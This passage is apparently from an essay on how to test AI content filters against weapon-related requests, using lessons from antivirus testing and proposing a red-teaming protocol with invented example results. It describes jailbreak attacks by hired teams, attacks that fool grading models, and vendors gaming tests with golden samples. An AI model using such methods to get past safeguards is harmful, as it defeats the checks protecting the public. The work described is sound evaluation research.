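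F1 = 2*pd* / (*p* + *d*).

The usual test of a malware classifier shuffles all the apps, trains the classifier on nine tenths of them, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every app has been tested. The malware classifiers DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 on this test, where a perfect score is 1. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. Shuffling had let the classifiers learn from malware families that did not yet exist when the apps they were tested on appeared.

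Their rule for splitting the data has three parts:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. The harmful and harmless examples in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by which Android functions they use.
3. The harmful share of the test must match real use.

The third part matters because a higher base rate raises precision and therefore F1. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 10% of the test apps are malicious, its precision is 64% and its F1 is 0.71. If 90% are malicious, its precision rises to 99% and its F1 to 0.89. MaMaDroid's best published score, 0.99, came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware.

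Following the rule also changed the ranking. MaMaDroid had the best published score, but a third classifier, built on deep learning, had the highest average over the two years of testing (0.64), although DREBIN was ahead of it for the first few months. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers can remain inconsistent over time even with regular retraining.

Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew on. This made the labels more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the hardest cases. A filter test needs to include the hard cases, because ambiguous requests cause most of the trouble.

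Outsiders rarely know when a developer last trained its filter, so a tester should write or collect the attacks after the version under test is in service. The harmless prompts should date from the same months. If they are a year older, a filter could look accurate merely by treating the names of outdated models as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

### Fifty monitored laptops

Laboratory tests leave out the people who use the product. To include them, Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013) modelled their study, *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, on a medical trial. They sold 50 people in Montréal identical laptops at a discount, with Trend Micro's antivirus software and monitoring tools installed. For four months the participants used the laptops as their own and brought them in for monthly inspections. Anyone who attended every session got the price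 of the laptop back.

The antivirus software caught 95 different threats on 19 of the 50 laptops. The inspections found 20 more suspected threats that it had missed. A fuller analysis, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018), counted all 20 as misses, which gives a detection rate of 95 out of 115, or 83%. The rate rises to 92% without the 12 that were merely unwanted software. Two commercial labs had given Trend Micro 98% and 99% in the same period.

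The gap is suggestive, but the trial was too small to measure it well. One participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. The researchers could not be sure they had found every miss, and the earlier paper had cleared two of the files that the later one counted. The two papers also name different Trend Micro products, so the lab scores may not describe quite the same software. Trend Micro helped fund the work, although the result was not favorable to it. The researchers recommended at least 200 participants per product for comparisons between products.

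User complaints would have been a poor substitute for the inspections, because in seven of the 15 reports connected with missed threats, the participant had noticed nothing strange. A content filter's misses are even less likely to be reported, since a user who sought a harmful answer has no reason to complain about getting one.

A similar trial would reveal little about the attacks a filter misses, since 200 ordinary volunteers would almost certainly include nobody trying to build a weapon. But it would measure false alarms very well. A tester could pay for the subscriptions of 200 biologists and security engineers and count how often the filter interrupted their work over four months. Invented harmless prompts can't show this, because whoever writes them has to guess what biologists ask.

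### Live threats against the complete product

AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) tested complete products on about 200 malicious web addresses, using much the same method as the lab's 2012 test. The lab examines tens of thousands of addresses a year and discards many because they are duplicates, disappear during the test, or carry attacks that fail on an up-to-date computer.

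AV-Comparatives warns that a score of 100% applies only to the widespread samples in the test. By the rule of three, a product that misses none of 200 threats might still miss up to about 1.5% of similar ones. False alarms also count. AV-Comparatives gave lower awards to products with many false alarms in its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), which covered 20 products.

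For a hosted model, the complete product includes trained refusal, every filter and the provider's account bans. Testers whose accounts the provider has promised not to close are measuring only part of it. The cost to break should include the new accounts an attacker has to buy to replace banned ones.

### Judging harm and finding strong attacks

An antivirus tester can run a file and see whether it encrypts anything. Nobody can test a set of weapon instructions that way. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), point out that even people have difficulty judging whether instructions for a bomb would work unless they are experts. Testers therefore often ask another language model to grade the answers, which can go wrong in several ways:

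- Many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless.
- An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, so a real success goes down as a failure.
- A filter that resembles the judge gets an undeserved score. In the extreme case, a developer could use the judge itself as the filter. No answer that the judge considers harmful would then get through, and the filter would score perfectly however much harm the two of them missed.

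Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. This catches false successes but not real ones scored as failures, as happened with FAR.AI's automated grader. Experts should therefore read a random sample of the failures too. If a judge records 1,000 failures and experts find six real successes in a random sample of 200, the judge has probably missed about 30 in all.

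The tester also has to decide what counts as an attack. The test should count only information that the attacker did not supply, because a user who pastes in a harmful text and gets the model to repeat it has learned nothing.

Strong attacks on language models are hard to automate, according to Rando and colleagues. Attacks on image classifiers are easier to automate because a program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel affects the result. Words can't change slightly in this way, and at the time of their paper, people were still better than programs at finding the worst cases. Automated search has since improved, as the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers showed, so a test should let skilled people use any automated tools they like.

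Rando and colleagues also complain that developers update hosted models without announcing it, which makes results impossible to reproduce. A tester can't prevent this but can detect much of it by sending the same 50 control prompts every day. If several verdicts change overnight, the developer has probably changed something, and the tester should report results from before and after the change separately.

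### A protocol and two invented filters

Suppose two developers each sell a hosted model with a filter against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. A tester could compare filter A with filter B as follows:

1. **Buy access.** Ordinary people open accounts on the tester's behalf and pay the normal price.
2. **Measure false alarms.** The tester replays 100,000 recent exchanges donated by volunteers and has experts read the ones that the filter blocks. If 100 of those are harmless, the false positive rate is 0.10%, give or take 0.02 percentage points.
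3. **Measure detection.** The tester sends 500 harmful requests, all written after the filter went into service. Some are plain and some use known jailbreaks.
4. **Hire attackers.** Forty teams of similar experience draw lots, and 20 go to each filter. A team may spend up to $10,000, counting an hour of work as $100 and including computing and replacement accounts. It practises on its own questions and sees only what a customer would see. It succeeds if its technique gets detailed answers to eight of ten questions that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen.
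5. **Grade the severity.** Specialists who don't know which model wrote an answer judge how much it would help an attacker beyond what is already available.
6. **Time the repair.** The tester reports each successful technique, waits for the developer to announce a fix, and then tries 100 reworded versions.

All the results in the table are invented.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
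| Harmless exchanges blocked | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| New harmful requests detected | 97% | 94% |
| Teams that broke it for $300 or less | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| For $1,000 or less | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| For $3,000 or less | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| For $10,000 or less | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Breaks that gave serious help | 11 of 18 | 4 of 9 |
| Typical time from report to fix | 60 hours | 20 hours |
| Reworded versions blocked after the fix | 55% | 90% |

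On a graph of the share of successful teams against budget, A's curve stays close to zero up to $1,000 and then climbs steeply to 90%. B's curve rises early and flattens out at 45%. The curves cross between $1,000 and $3,000, so A is the better filter against attackers with small budgets and B against those with larger ones.

Twenty teams per filter are barely enough to support this. If the filters were equally strong, a gap as wide as the one at $1,000 would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and one as wide as the gap at $10,000 less than 1% of the time. The difference at $3,000 could easily be due to chance.

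This pattern could arise if B had a single gap that experienced attackers tend to find quickly, while A had no obvious gap but could be broken by patient searching. One good repair might then remove most of the easy breaks in B, and the tester should run the attack again to check. A company that mainly worries about bored customers would choose A. For a filter against weapons, B's flatter curve matters more, provided that its developer has closed the gap. A test with only the 500 prepared requests would have ranked A first and missed these differences.

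Comparing the detection rates is fair only because both filters block the same share of harmless exchanges. The tester can arrange this for a guardrail whose threshold customers can adjust, but on a hosted model the developer controls the threshold. If B blocked 1% of harmless exchanges, the tester should publish both rates and not rank the two filters on detection, unless the developers agreed to an additional test with thresholds set so that both filters block the same share.

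### Notice, secrecy and the right of reply

Anonymous purchase is meant to prevent a repeat of the Qihoo affair, in which a vendor sent testers a different product from the one its customers used. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) calls such a version a "golden sample". Under the standard, vendors who choose to participate must disclose any unusual differences between the tested product and the public one, and any feature that interferes with accurate testing. In return, they may check how the tester has configured their product and comment on the results. No vendor may revise its product during a test to influence the outcome, but ordinary updates can continue.

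These rules depend on vendors' honesty and willingness to take part. According to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), only two of the eight vendors tested became participants, and the other six made no formal disclosures. Buying accounts anonymously works whether or not the developer cooperates. A tester could also run some of the same requests through accounts that the developer knows about. A large difference between the two sets of results would be a warning sign.

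Testers can give vendors advance notice and still keep parts of a test secret. The 2019 standard requires testers to send vendors a plan at least five working days before the test starts, but the plan may give a start window of up to three months. A filter tester could announce the purpose, methods and scoring while keeping the accounts and questions secret.

The right of reply is harder to combine with secrecy, because developers can't contest a question they have never seen. The tester could score every filter first, then show each developer the items its filter got wrong, and never use those items again. In one malware test with 21 vendors, AV-Comparatives received 38 disputes from nine of them and accepted 25. No award or ranking changed. The lab had evidently included some doubtful samples, and it lost little by hearing the objections. AMTSO's standard lets testers charge for disputes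 or restrict evidence to paying clients. A filter test should offer both for free, because otherwise small developers will have less chance than large ones to correct mistakes.

### Who should run the tests

Government institutes are well suited to judge severity in biology and chemistry because they can employ people with security clearances and keep dangerous answers in secure facilities. But a government may also be the developer's customer or regulator, and after the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a developer might reasonably hesitate to show officials every weakness.

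Nonprofits such as FAR.AI have less power over developers and are better placed to publish rankings. But they need funding, and those that also test models before release need the developers' goodwill.

Paid laboratories have already begun to move from antivirus products into this field. SecureIQLab wrote its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a plan for testing AI security products, to comply with the antivirus standard. The lab gave notice on 23 March, started on 4 April and published on 20 July, according to AMTSO's register entry, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). The question of who pays for testing, familiar from antivirus, also arises here. NSS Labs, which has revived the name of a company that closed in 2020, published a white paper on testing guardrails with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft, according to IT Brief UK's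 *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026).

On 2 September 2026, AMTSO also adopted guidelines for testing products that protect AI agents, according to its *Documents* page. The June draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), lists 14 contributors, mostly from antivirus vendors, other security companies and testing labs. None is listed as working for a leading model developer. This may keep the developers' interests from shaping the guidelines, but it also leaves out their expertise.

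Only developers can search real traffic for attacks that succeeded, so they should do this and publish how many they find, with an outside auditor checking a sample of the records. They should not choose the attackers or decide which breaches of the filter count.

Government institutes can grade answers about weapons, nonprofits can run the attacks on hosted models, and paid laboratories can test the guardrails that companies buy. Whoever runs a test should disclose who funded it and any other business they have with the companies being tested.

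### Publication and legal protection

A tester can publish the methods, the cost curves and the number of breaks without printing a working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues did roughly this with FAR.AI's leaderboard, printing shortened examples and sending the full transcripts privately to the affected providers. If a filter is still open to attack, the tester should hold the results until the developer repairs it or a deadline of perhaps 90 days passes. Without a deadline, a developer could block publication of a bad result by never fixing the problem.

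Anonymous testing often breaks a provider's terms of service, which is why Young's comparison of guardrails left out the filters of OpenAI and Anthropic. In its principles for third-party testing, Sophos asks security vendors to drop "arbitrary and excessive restrictions" on testing and publishing. AMTSO's standard lets a vendor ask to be left out of a test, but the tester may refuse. Model developers could adopt both ideas by promising in their terms not to sue or permanently ban anyone who follows a recognised protocol.

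The promise needs a way to tell testers from attackers who claim to be testers after they are caught. Before starting, a tester could deposit the plan, the names of its staff and a list of its accounts with an independent body. If the provider's monitoring worked and it closed an account, as it should, the body could later confirm that the account belonged to a test. Developers can't waive criminal law, so testers will also need legal protection granted by the government in countries where obtaining weapon instructions may be an offence.

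### Objections

#### The cost

In the invented example, the forty expert teams would spend at most about $262,000 in total, because each team stops as soon as it succeeds. That is a small sum for a leading developer but far too much to spend on a university's free guardrail.

Automated tests can reduce the number of expert tests needed. In FAR.AI's data on the two models it broke, the subjects each model protected worst against random search were largely the ones it protected worst against expert attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement). A tester could therefore run an automated search on every filter and hire expert teams only for the filters that the search doesn't break. Since this evidence comes from weak models, automated search can't replace expert teams for strong ones.

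#### Attackers without a budget limit

Nasr and colleagues set a standard that puts no limit on an attacker's computing power. Every filter tested so far would probably fail it, so ranking the failures might seem pointless.

Their standard is right for a developer who claims that a filter can't be broken, but it doesn't help a customer choose between two filters that can be broken. Safes can be broken too, so they are rated by how many minutes they withstand an expert with particular tools. The cost curve provides a similar rating for filters. It also makes clear that each filter can fail, since every curve would presumably reach 100% if the budgets went high enough.

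A more serious worry is that curves go out of date. As AI gets cheaper and better at finding jailbreaks, an attack that costs $10,000 today may cost $1,000 in a year or two. Testers should therefore date each curve and repeat the attack at least whenever the developer releases a new model or much better attack tools appear.

#### Help for attackers

Criminals could use a published ranking to choose which model to try first. Timm and colleagues themselves warn that people could try other models when one refuses them. But attackers can already compare models cheaply, as FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 show, while few customers have the skill or permission to run their own tests. Keeping the results secret would mostly keep them from customers, and it would spare the developers with the weakest filters any pressure to improve.

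This answer is weaker for downloadable models, because fixes don't reach the copies already in circulation, so a low score remains useful to attackers for as long as those copies exist. For these models, a tester should publish the overall result but withhold the breakdown by subject and technique, which would help an attacker more than it would help most buyers.
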